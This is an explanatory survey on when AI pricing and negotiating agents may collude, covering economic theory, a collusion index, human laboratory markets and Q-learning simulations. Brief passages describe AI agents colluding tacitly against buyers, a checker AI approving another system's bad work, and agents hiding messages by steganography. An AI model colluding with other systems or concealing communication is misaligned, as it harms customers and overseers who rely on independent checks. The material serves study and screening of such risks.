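# Which features of agent ecosystems make emergent collusion among AI systems likely

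## What collusion among AI agents is and what a risk screen does

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation between programs that are supposed to compete with or check one another, at the expense of the people they serve or trade with. In the standard case, several sellers each let software set their prices, and prices settle well above the competitive level. Economists have studied collusion between people for decades and have identified many market conditions that favour it, such as few sellers, similar products and prices that everyone can see. They identified most of these conditions with human managers in mind, and it is still an open question which ones matter when software sells, bids and negotiates.

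### Agents, principals and ecosystems

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone over many steps. Most of the agents that matter here run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines such an agent by its loop, in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result returns to the model, which plans the next step. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. An agent ecosystem is a setting in which agents of several principals interact, together with its rules, communication channels and participants.

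An online marketplace is the clearest example of an agent ecosystem. Several large retailers sell the same kinds of goods on one site, and each has a sales agent that sets prices to raise that retailer's profit margin. A negotiation can also be an ecosystem. A company that needs server hardware gives a procurement agent a spending limit of $20,000, and the agent bargains for several days with the suppliers' selling agents. Both cases come from Reid and colleagues. In a hypothetical third case, three firms sell machine translation through paid APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program use another's service). Each agent adjusts its firm's fee per call, and the customers' agents choose a supplier again for each job.

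Little of this yet runs at scale on language models. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The agents that dealt with outsiders mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. Older kinds of software have interacted for longer. For example, automated bidders for advertising space already compete in auctions that clear in milliseconds.

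### When cooperation becomes collusion

People usually want agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict involve too little cooperation, whereas the paper defines collusion as cooperation that nobody outside the group of cooperating agents wants.

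Collusion and legitimate cooperation can look much the same. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily pool of API credits. When each agent uses the service freely, the credits run out and every task stalls. The agents can avoid this if each limits its use as long as the others do. In a marketplace, the same restraint means that each seller refrains from undercutting as long as the others do, and customers pay higher prices. The test therefore has to be who the restraint harms. This test is often hard to apply, and *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists distinguishing collusion from legitimate cooperation as one of the field's research priorities.

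Collusion can do harm without raising prices. Several AI safety proposals use one system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these depend on the two systems not cooperating. If the checker approves the other's bad work, it harms the principal who relied on the check. Collusion here therefore covers any conduct by which nominal rivals or independent checkers gain together while harming the people they serve or trade with.

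Collusion is explicit when the parties reach it by communicating. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 British case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Tacit collusion arises only from the parties watching and reacting to each other. In Reid and colleagues' marketplace example, each sales agent observes that rivals match its price cuts, which erodes everyone's margin, and that they often follow its price rises. Without exchanging any messages, each agent separately concludes that high prices are more profitable.

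The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may be less clear for software. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents can communicate in forms very different from human ones, including messages hidden in innocent-looking text (steganography). Agents' decisions can also match because a common process produced them. For example, two pricing agents that run on the same model may make the same choice without communicating, and it is not clear that "tacit" describes this either.

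"Emergent" describes where the collusion came from, which is a separate question from whether it is explicit or tacit. Collusion is emergent if no principal asked for it and no designer built it in. The poster sellers' collusion was explicit but not emergent, since people had agreed on it beforehand. A programmer who writes the rule "match the rival, never go lower" may produce tacit collusion that is not emergent either. Two agents with a chat channel could agree on a price in plain English without anyone having suggested it, which would be both explicit and emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), in a discussion of energy markets, describes tacit collusion as explainable in principle but unpredictable in its detailed course.

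Firms also have less incentive to correct emergent collusion than agent faults such as overpaying or leaking data. As Reid and colleagues observe, a firm whose agent has drifted into collusion makes more money, while consumers bear the cost.

Harrington (2006) notes in *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels* that collusion is illegal in most countries when it is explicit. The main British prohibition applies to an agreement or "concerted practice" between firms. Sellers that reach high prices purely by watching one another may have neither, but the CMA can still act through a market investigation, without having to prove a common understanding.

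### The pricing game and the collusion index

Most research on the subject uses some version of Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers set prices and buyers choose between them. If two sellers with the same product and the same cost per unit compete only once, both end up charging cost, because if either charged more, the other could charge slightly less and take every customer.

Repetition changes this. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) suppose that the two sellers share the market at a high price and that any undercutting sets off a price war. A seller that undercuts gets nearly the whole market's profit for one round instead of half of it, then earns no more than normal profit in every later round. Whether the high price lasts depends on how much the sellers value later profit, which is measured by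 their discount factor.

Researchers measure the result on a scale set by two prices. At the competitive price, or one-shot Nash equilibrium, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. This price is above cost when buyers see some difference between the products, so even competing sellers make some profit. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit and is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. In the default market of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a unit costs $1, the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925.

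The collusion index gives the position of average profit between those two points. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) has it in the usual form:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each seller would earn 8 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and actually earns 14, the index is (14 − 8) ÷ (20 − 8) = 0.5. The sellers have gained half of the extra profit that perfect collusion could bring.

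Prices can be high even when the index is low, because profit falls again once prices pass the monopoly level and drive buyers away. Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each sells 0.2 × (20 − p) units when both charge the same price p. Suppose also that the incentive to win each other's customers puts the competitive price at 2.25.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each (rounded) | Index from profits | Index from prices |
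|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (competitive) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.50 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10.00 (monopoly) | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 15.50 | 14 | 0.5 | 1.71 |
| 17.75 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

At a price of 17.75, buyers pay almost eight times the competitive price, but the profit index is zero, so the market would look competitive from that number alone. The last column applies the same formula to prices instead of profits, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) does, and shows the high price. Because the index can be calculated from either profits or prices, a value of 0.5 in two papers may describe quite different markets.

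The index also depends on how profits are averaged across sellers. Suppose one seller earns 20 and the other earns 8, its competitive profit. The simple average is 14, which gives an index of 0.5. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) instead uses a geometric mean, which falls to zero whenever one seller makes only its competitive profit, because a defection by one seller should count heavily against collusion. A variant in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses the lowest-earning firm's profit and would also give zero here. Both measures can therefore rate a market as fully competitive even when one seller charges far too much.

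There is a deeper disagreement about what a positive index proves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* treats profits above the competitive level as something only collusion can achieve. That seems too strong, because a pricing program that has never tried a lower price, and so never learned that undercutting is profitable, will also earn more than the competitive profit without any understanding between the sellers. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard for tacit collusion, requiring both that joint payoffs exceed the competitive benchmark and that the agents respond to one another's past conduct in a way that makes deviation unprofitable. The index measures only the payoffs, so to establish the second condition an experimenter has to make one agent cut its price and observe how the others respond.

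### What colluders need

Competition authorities have a working list of four conditions needed to sustain such an arrangement. Verouden (2004), in *The Role Of Market Shares And Market Concentration Indices*, summarised it from the European Commission's merger guidelines of that year.

- **A shared idea of what to do.** Many different prices could in principle hold, so the sellers must settle on one, or on a rule such as "follow the last increase". The simpler the market, the easier this is.
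- **A way to notice cheating.** On a marketplace with public prices a rival's agent can read a price cut as soon as it appears. A discount inside a private negotiation may never come to light.
- **A way to punish it.** Ivaldi and colleagues add two conditions: the punishment must cost the cheat more than cheating gains, and the others must still find it in their interest to carry it out when the time comes.
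- **No outsiders who undo it.** If a new seller can enter at a lower price, or if a large customer can take its business elsewhere, the high price collapses however well the colluders behave towards one another.

The Commission has replaced the 2004 guidelines with new ones that apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The framework still looks likely to last. In the draft that the industry group ERT (2026) attached to its consultation response, the chapter on coordination still has headings for reaching terms, for monitoring and deterrence, and for disruption.

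None of the four parts refers to intent or conversation, so the list might apply to software. A program can detect a price cut and respond to it without any concept of a cartel.

### Structural and behavioural screens

A screen is a quick first test that picks out markets for a closer look. Harrington insists that a flag justifies an investigation but not a prosecution. A structural screen flags a market for conditions such as few firms, uniform products and stable demand, before anyone has looked at conduct. Harrington had heard that the Dutch competition authority used this method with some success, including in the shrimp trade, though he doubted its accuracy in general. A behavioural screen flags a market for patterns in prices, bids or messages. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, prices climbed gradually from mid-1991 until late 1992, levelled off, and fell when the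 cartel broke up.

Behavioural screens need conduct to examine, so in a live market they can be used only after buyers may have begun overpaying. The CMA is already screening for algorithmic collusion, but there are reasons to want an earlier warning in agent ecosystems. According to Harrington, collusion is probably easiest to detect when firms switch from competing to colluding, because the data then show a break. A marketplace in which agents have set prices since it opened may have no competitive period to compare with. Tacit collusion also leaves no messages to find, and the principals who could report it profit from it.

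Testing each agent before release does not fill the gap, because a pricing agent tested alone has no other agent to collude with. Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for building and testing today's AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact with one another. A structural screen needs no data on conduct, so an operator can apply it while the marketplace's rules are still a draft, as long as it knows how many sellers will be admitted, which prices they will see and how often they may change their own. Another option is to put the agents of several firms into a simulated market before launch and run the behavioural screen on what they do there. The shared test environments that Reid and colleagues propose would be suitable for this.

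## What economic theory predicts about the conditions for collusion

In the repeated pricing game, a high price lasts only if the sellers' discount factor is high enough. Economists call the minimum the critical discount factor, and they judge whether a market condition makes collusion easier or harder by whether it lowers or raises this threshold.

### The incentive condition

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same unit cost and all charge the same high price. Together they earn π per round, so each earns π/n. Profit one round later counts for δ times as much as profit now, where δ is the discount factor, and profit two rounds later counts for δ². A seller that keeps to the high price for ever values its income at

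(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

If it undercuts slightly, it takes the whole market and earns π in that round. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as cheating if (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share of the market and can take more of it from the others by undercutting them.

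Real price wars may leave sellers with some profit, and a cheater may not win the whole market. The same comparison gives a general form:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − punishment profit)

The numerator is what a cheater gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its profit then falls once the others respond. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an experiment in which people or an algorithm set prices for two firms, each firm sells 30 units and earns 120 at the collusive price of 4. A firm that undercuts to 3 sells 60 units and earns 180, but earns nothing in the price war that follows. The threshold is therefore (180 − 120) ÷ (180 − 0), or one third. It is lower than the usual one half because the experiment allowed only whole-number prices, so a cheater had to cut its price by a quarter to win the market. In theory,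 a marketplace that forces sellers to change prices in large steps makes collusion slightly easier.

Both formulas assume that rivals respond in the very next round. If they notice the cheating only after k rounds, the cheater collects the whole market's profit k times, which is worth π × (1 − δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ). The condition for n sellers becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two sellers and a delay of ten rounds, the discount factor has to be at least 0.93 instead of 0.5. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives each seller its own threshold because sellers may differ in patience and in how well they can detect cheating.

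Sellers can collude even if one of them is impatient. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two patient sellers accept small shares of the market and leave the rest to an impatient third. If the patient sellers have a discount factor of 0.9, each will keep colluding for 10% of the market. The third seller then gets 80% and will collude at a discount factor as low as 0.2. Sellers that cannot communicate would probably have trouble arriving at such an unequal split.

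### How market conditions move the threshold

Ivaldi and colleagues start from the two-seller market and change one condition at a time.

| Change to the two-seller market | Critical discount factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| There are n sellers | 1 − 1/n | n = 5: 0.80 |
| An entrant ruins the high price in any later round with probability μ | 1/(2 − μ) | μ = 0.5: 0.67 |
| Sellers can change prices only every T rounds | (1/2)^(1/T) | T = 10: 0.93 |
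| Demand grows by a fraction g each round | 1/(2(1 + g)) | g = 0.1: 0.45 |
| Demand is randomly a fraction ε above or below average | (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) | ε = 0.5: 0.60 |
| An innovation displaces the sellers with probability ρ each round | 1/(2(1 − ρ)) | ρ = 0.1: 0.56 |
| One seller has a cost advantage of size γ | 1/(2 − γ) | γ = 0.5: 0.67 |
| The smaller seller has a fraction λ of the larger one's capacity | 1/(1 + λ) | λ = 0.5: 0.67 |

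Entry, growth and innovation all change how much future profit sellers would lose if collusion broke down. An entrant that charges the competitive price wipes out that round's collusive profit even if the existing sellers have all kept to the collusive price, so they have less to lose from a price war. If the chance of entry is one half in each round, two sellers need as much patience to sustain collusion as three sellers who face no entry. Innovation has a similar effect, and once the chance of displacement reaches one half per round, no amount of patience is enough. Firms that sell access to AI models may be closer to this case than retailers are, because new models replace old ones so quickly.

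Market growth makes later rounds more valuable and so lowers the threshold, while decline raises it. Courts and the European Commission have nevertheless tended to treat growth as an obstacle to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest this is because growing markets attract entrants. If so, growth should help colluders only where something, such as a patent, keeps newcomers out.

Swings in demand hinder collusion because cheating is most tempting when demand peaks, while the punishment comes in rounds of ordinary demand. Predictable swings hinder it more. If demand swings by 50%, the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.60 when the swings are random and about 0.63 when high and low rounds alternate, since the price war then begins just as demand drops. Sellers can reduce the temptation by charging less in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted in 1986. *Algorithmic Collusion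 under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found this pattern in Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error what each price is worth, when their discount factor was in a middle range.

Large irregular orders have the same effect as a boom. If one order is worth m ordinary rounds of trade, two sellers will share it without undercutting each other only if δ ≥ m/(1 + m), which is 0.91 for an order ten times the usual size. Buyers can exploit this. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion, which made each auction more valuable to win and auctions less frequent. More generally, powerful buyers make collusion less profitable even where they do not prevent it. How strongly buyers react to price does not affect the threshold in the basic model, because it changes the gain from cheating and the loss from a price war in equal proportion. It does affect the price colluders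 want to set.

Differences between sellers usually raise the discount factor needed to sustain collusion. Suppose buyers will pay up to $10, and one seller has a unit cost of $2 and the other $4. In a price war, the low-cost seller can still profit by charging just under $4, so it has less to lose from one. If the two split the market equally, the low-cost seller needs a discount factor of 0.67 to keep colluding. Giving it a larger share lowers this to 0.57 at best, because the high-cost seller must also be willing to keep colluding. A quality advantage works the same way. Differences in capacity matter because a large seller can take many customers from a small one, which has little spare capacity to retaliate with. This holds only while the small seller cannot serve the whole market. Once it can, the capacity gap no longer matters, and any further capacity makes collusion harder by increasing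 what a cheater can sell.

Differences in product style, rather than quality, have no clear effect on collusion. Customers loyal to one style are hard to win over, so a firm gains less by undercutting its rivals but also loses less in a price war. Similar products make it easier for a firm to infer its rivals' prices from its own sales, which may be why competition authorities usually count similarity as a risk.

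Firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily, because they can punish cheating in one market by competing in another. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that are the only sellers in one market and face a third firm in another. Collusion in the second market alone would require a discount factor of 0.67. If the two firms treat both markets as a single arrangement and leave the third firm a bigger share of the second market, 0.6 is enough. An agent that sells hundreds of products against the same rivals has many such opportunities if it connects what happens in one product's market with what happens in another's.

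Some of these conditions deserve more weight than others. Ivaldi and colleagues put low entry barriers, rare interaction and rapid innovation first, because any one of them makes collusion unlikely. They put the number of sellers and how similar those sellers are next. They place transparency in the last group, though they call it a key factor there.

### What changes at machine speed

For a firm that can borrow and lend freely, patience depends on the interest rate. If the rate per round is R, one euro next round is worth 1/(1 + R) euros now. Putting this into the basic condition gives a limit on the number of sellers:

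n ≤ 1 + 1/R

If the interest rate is 10% a year and sellers change prices once a year, at most 11 sellers can collude. If they can change prices every hour, the hourly interest rate is about 0.0011%, and the limit rises to about 92,000 sellers.

| Time from a price cut to the response | Interest over that time | Most sellers that can collude |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 11 |
| One month | 0.80% | 126 |
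| One day | 0.026% | 3,830 |
| One hour | 0.0011% | about 92,000 |

The relevant delay is the time between a price cut and the response to it. Sellers that reprice hourly but learn of a secret discount only after a month are still limited to 126, the same as if they repriced monthly. Faster software helps colluders only to the extent that they learn of price cuts quickly enough to use it.

The figure of 92,000 sellers means that, at this speed, impatience no longer prevents collusion, though no real market has that many sellers holding up one price. The sellers would still have to settle on a price without meeting, tell a rival's cheating from ordinary noise in their sales, and detect it soon enough. New entrants could also defeat the collusion. A screen for agent marketplaces should therefore give transparency more weight than Ivaldi and colleagues gave it for mergers between ordinary firms.

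Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) present an OECD assessment in which algorithms favour collusion by increasing transparency and the frequency of interaction, but hinder it through innovation and cost differences. The assessment rates their effect on entry barriers as ambiguous.

The calculation also assumes that the software values future profit as much as the firm that owns it does. An agent whose instructions mention only today's profit has little reason to give up a sale now for higher prices next month. An agent that negotiates a single contract and then shuts down has no later rounds, unless its principal sends another agent that continues the same strategy.

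Buyers can undo some of the effect of speed by combining all their purchases into one order a year, which brings the limit back down to 11 sellers, however fast the software is. A single unusually large order does much less to disrupt collusion. At 10% interest, it would have to be worth about ten and a half years of ordinary trade before one of two colluding sellers would gain by cheating.

### When faster reactions make collusion harder

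All this assumes that sellers eventually learn for certain that a rival has cheated. They may not when prices are negotiated privately, because a seller may see only its own sales, and a drop in those sales could come from either weak demand or a rival's secret discount.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how sellers can sustain collusion when they see only the market price, which depends on demand as well as on how much they choose to produce. Whenever the price falls below a trigger price, all of them produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to restricting output. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so everyone knows that a low price came from weak demand. They still have to return to competitive output when the price falls, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

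A simpler version in Ivaldi and colleagues' report can be used to calculate the cost of price wars. Two sellers set prices, and in some rounds demand disappears. A seller that sells nothing cannot tell whether it has been unlucky or undercut. If the discount factor is 0.95 and demand disappears in 10% of rounds, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts two rounds, and such wars cost the sellers about 16% of what they could earn if they trusted each other. If demand instead disappears in 30% of rounds, the wars must last three rounds and cost about 45%. If it disappears in more than half of rounds, even endless price wars cannot deter cheating.

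Price wars are poor evidence of competition. In Green and Porter's model, a cartel that is working as intended also produces repeated collapses in price, so they objected to the common view that such collapses show a cartel failing to form.

Noise also changes how speed affects collusion. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that the hourly example combines: a lower interest rate, a shorter wait before anyone can act again, and a shorter delay before information arrives. When everyone can see what the others do, all three have the same effect. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

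In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved that when two sellers of an identical product compete in quantities, the most they can earn falls to the competitive level as the time between moves shrinks towards zero. The proof requires noisy information to arrive continuously, without sudden revealing events, and to depend only on total output, so that it cannot show which seller cheated.

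When prices are noisy and rounds are short enough, needless price wars wipe out the gains from collusion. Let Δ be the time between moves. The sellers' gain from colluding for one round is proportional to Δ. To deter cheating, they must start a price war whenever the average price in a round falls below some cutoff. But the average over a short round is mostly noise, so a cutoff strict enough to deter cheating also triggers price wars when no one has cheated. The chance of such a false alarm shrinks only about as fast as the square root of Δ. If rounds become 100 times shorter, the gain per round falls by a factor of 100, but the chance of a false alarm falls by a factor of only about ten.

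In a numerical example with interest at 10% a year, full collusion would raise each seller's profit 12.5% above the competitive level. If the sellers can move 100 times a year, they can gain at most 1.5%, a collusion index of 0.12. They could gain more if they could move less often.

Fast sellers cannot avoid the daily noise by judging one another on monthly averages if they can still adjust their output during the month. A seller that has seen high prices in the first two weeks knows that a price war is unlikely and produces more in the last two. Real cartels have got around the problem by changing what they observe. The producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to hold a target price and failed, partly because they could not tell who was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold more than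 its allotment had to buy from those that had sold less. This information came more slowly, but it showed which companies had sold too much.

The impossibility result is narrower than its title suggests. Some collusion can survive even when sellers react quickly, if bad news comes in sudden, clear events, such as a buyer's agent showing one supplier a lower quote from another. Collusion can also survive if products differ enough for the sellers to work out who cheated. The general idea still has some experimental support. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated production game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing output. With noisy prices, quick reactions no longer helped the players collude.

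A screen that counts frequent repricing as a collusion risk in every market would therefore make mistakes. Frequent repricing should count as a risk where sellers can see one another's prices. Where agents make private deals and learn about rivals only through their own sales, it may protect against collusion, but an operator that began publishing each seller's monthly sales would remove that protection.

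### How collusion starts

A market that satisfies the incentive condition can still be competitive. Charging the competitive price in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, because no seller gains by raising its price alone. Many prices between the competitive price and the monopoly price would usually persist as well if the sellers reached them. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95. Five prices, from 0 to 4, could each persist in that market, and only two of them were collusive.

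Results of this kind are known as folk theorems. A standard one, from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including monopoly. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) point out in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* that these theorems explain how an arrangement can be sustained but not how it begins. Even the trigger-price model has this gap. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that their sellers had made an explicit agreement, because the scheme was complicated and required close coordination.

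Conditions that make collusion easy to enforce may do little to help it start. If sellers use standard technology and offer nearly identical goods, the monopoly price may be easy to work out even when they can't see how much each of them sells. If products vary and the market is fully transparent, sellers can see every move but may not know which moves break the understanding. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion would count as cheating. An AI sales agent that sees a rival add free delivery would likewise have to judge whether the rival has broken the understanding.

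Collusion without communication is probably easiest for two petrol stations that can see each other's prices and change their own instantly. Green and colleagues accept that two such stations could reach the monopoly price by watching each other, but they think these circumstances are rare. They also mention petrol retailers in Canada who, according to the country's Competition Bureau, phoned one another to agree on prices and on when to raise them. If sellers in a market so close to the ideal case still needed to talk to each other, good conditions alone may not be enough for collusion. An online marketplace with public prices and automatic repricing is even closer to the ideal, and software can try far more price changes than a station manager can. The theory does not settle whether trying them would lead the agents to a collusive price or leave them at the competitive one.

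## Laboratory markets with people and with simple learning algorithms

In a laboratory market, the experimenters choose costs and demand, so they can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices exactly. They also decide who may talk to whom. This lets them see whether sellers who could collude in theory actually do, and what leads them to start.

### Experiments with human sellers

People who cannot talk to one another sometimes collude in pairs but hardly ever in larger groups. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reviews earlier experiments in which sellers choose how much to produce, and reports new ones with two to five sellers. Pairs colluded to some degree, groups of three produced about the competitive amount, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups produced so much that the price fell close to cost.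 Later experiments, reviewed in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, mostly found the same pattern. The difference between two sellers and three is less certain, and in one experiment it was not significant when the sellers were managers.

Letting participants talk to each other changes this. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had 168 students set prices in groups of two, four, six or eight. The market had 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the seller with the lowest price served everyone. In most groups, the sellers first played 29 rounds without communicating, seeing only one another's prices and profits. In the next 24 rounds, they could also exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing a price. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating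 Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, made the same comparison with 180 participants who chose quantities instead of prices. The table shows the collusion index calculated from the average profits in each experiment.

| Sellers | Setting prices, silent | Setting prices, with chat | Choosing quantities, silent | Choosing quantities, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
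| 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.17 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |

In the price-setting markets, chat raised the selling price most in groups of four, by 75, compared with 43 in pairs, 63 in groups of six and 54 in groups of eight. Pairs gained less because they already did fairly well without chat, and large groups kept to their agreements less well. In the quantity-setting markets, the gain kept growing with group size, though at a slowing rate. Chat raised the sellers' total profit by 168 with two sellers, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of market differ because one cheat leaves the other sellers with nothing when the lowest price takes every customer, whereas a seller that overproduces does the others less damage. A marketplace where agents sell near-identical goods is closer to the price-setting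 case.

These results fit the incentive condition badly. After round 20, the chance of another round was 5/6, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.83. Eight sellers need 0.875 to sustain collusion, so in theory they could not have colluded, yet with chat they kept the price at 55. Four sellers need only 0.75, so in theory they could have colluded, but without chat their price was 6. Some sellers without chat did try to start colluding by posting very high prices as a signal. More of them did this in larger groups, which raised the average posted price from 18 with four sellers to 29 with eight. The signals didn't work, and buyers bought from whoever had posted the lowest price.

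Communication can also keep prices high after it ends. In six further groups of four, Fonseca and Normann allowed chat first and then removed it. The price averaged 89 with chat and was still 67 afterwards, eleven times the price in silent groups of four. Groups that played both phases in silence stayed near the competitive price, so practice alone does not explain the high price after chat ended. The groups varied a lot and there were only six, but the finding suggests that closing a message channel might do little once sellers have agreed on a price and remember it.

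What people say to each other also affects prices. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that "soft" information (talk that others cannot verify) raised prices substantially, while "hard" information raised them only slightly. In an experiment described by the Berlin School of Economics, explicit communication produced joint price increases and indirect communication did not. People therefore seem to need more help agreeing on a plan than checking whether others follow it.

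These results make it harder to screen for collusion by market structure. Firms that can collude without communicating have little reason to risk a fine by talking, so cartels should be most common in groups too large to collude without talking. That may be why studies of real cartels find no simple link between concentration and collusion. An AI agent with a message channel might never weigh the risk of a fine against the gain from colluding. For such agents, the channel looks like a bigger risk factor than concentration, particularly with four or more sellers.

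The sellers in these experiments were identical, but Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and Bargaining in Asymmetric Cournot Duopoly*, gave one of two sellers lower costs. Pairs that could not communicate played roughly the competitive outcome. When chat was allowed, the high-cost seller gained at the other's expense, and low-cost sellers often declined to talk when they had the choice. These results fit the argument in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, that price signals are unlikely to be enough for collusion when unequal sellers disagree about the terms.

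Human experiments also tend to be short. When Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) extended one to 1,200 rounds, still far fewer than software can play, groups of two and three were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became more collusive.

### How a Q-learning seller works

To learn by trial and error, a Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation, with later profit discounted. After each round the program updates one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

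new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next row)

Here δ is the discount factor, the "next row" is the situation the program faces next, and α is the learning rate, the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose a seller has just earned 8, the old value is 150, and the best value in the next row is 160. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new value is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × (8 + 152) = 151. All other cells stay the same.

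Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest value in its current row, but sometimes it explores by picking an action at random. The probability of exploring usually starts high and shrinks towards zero, so the program tries nearly every action early on and later repeats those that seemed to work. It has no model of demand or of how its profit depends on a competitor.

### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

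Simulated sellers had already learned to charge high prices in Waltman and Kaymak (2008), but most of the current literature starts from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its simulations, two Q-learning programs sold slightly different products. The competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93, as in the example market given earlier. Each program could charge any of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It stored the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 possible prices in each situation, its table had 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95.

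A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds in a row, which usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues then measured the collusion index and repeated the experiment many times with different speeds of learning and exploration. The average index lay between about 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of settings, although the programs never exchanged messages.

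Adding sellers lowered the index slowly, from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Patience mattered more than the number of sellers. In this market, a seller earns 0.34 per round at the monopoly price, 0.41 in the round when it cheats and 0.22 under competition, so the general formula gives a critical discount factor of about 0.39 for full collusion. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below that, the average index fell to about 0.16. The result held when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when Calvano and colleagues added uncertainty.

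Calvano and colleagues also tested whether the programs punished undercutting. Once a session had settled, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, then let both choose freely again. In the next round the rival cut its price too, and a short price war followed before both prices climbed gradually back to where they had been. The program that had undercut lost more profit during this period than it had gained from undercutting. The rival's response looks very much like a punishment, though nobody had programmed it to punish.

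Later simulations found similar behaviour in other settings. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) lists several, including Klein's market in which sellers take turns, a market in which sellers choose quantities and demand is random, and Hettich's version with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

### The dispute over exploration

Critics of Calvano and colleagues mostly accept the high prices but doubt that the programs learned to punish. The dispute is framed in terms of "genuine" and "spurious" collusion, which come from *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises them, collusion is genuine when a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices high, and spurious when the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

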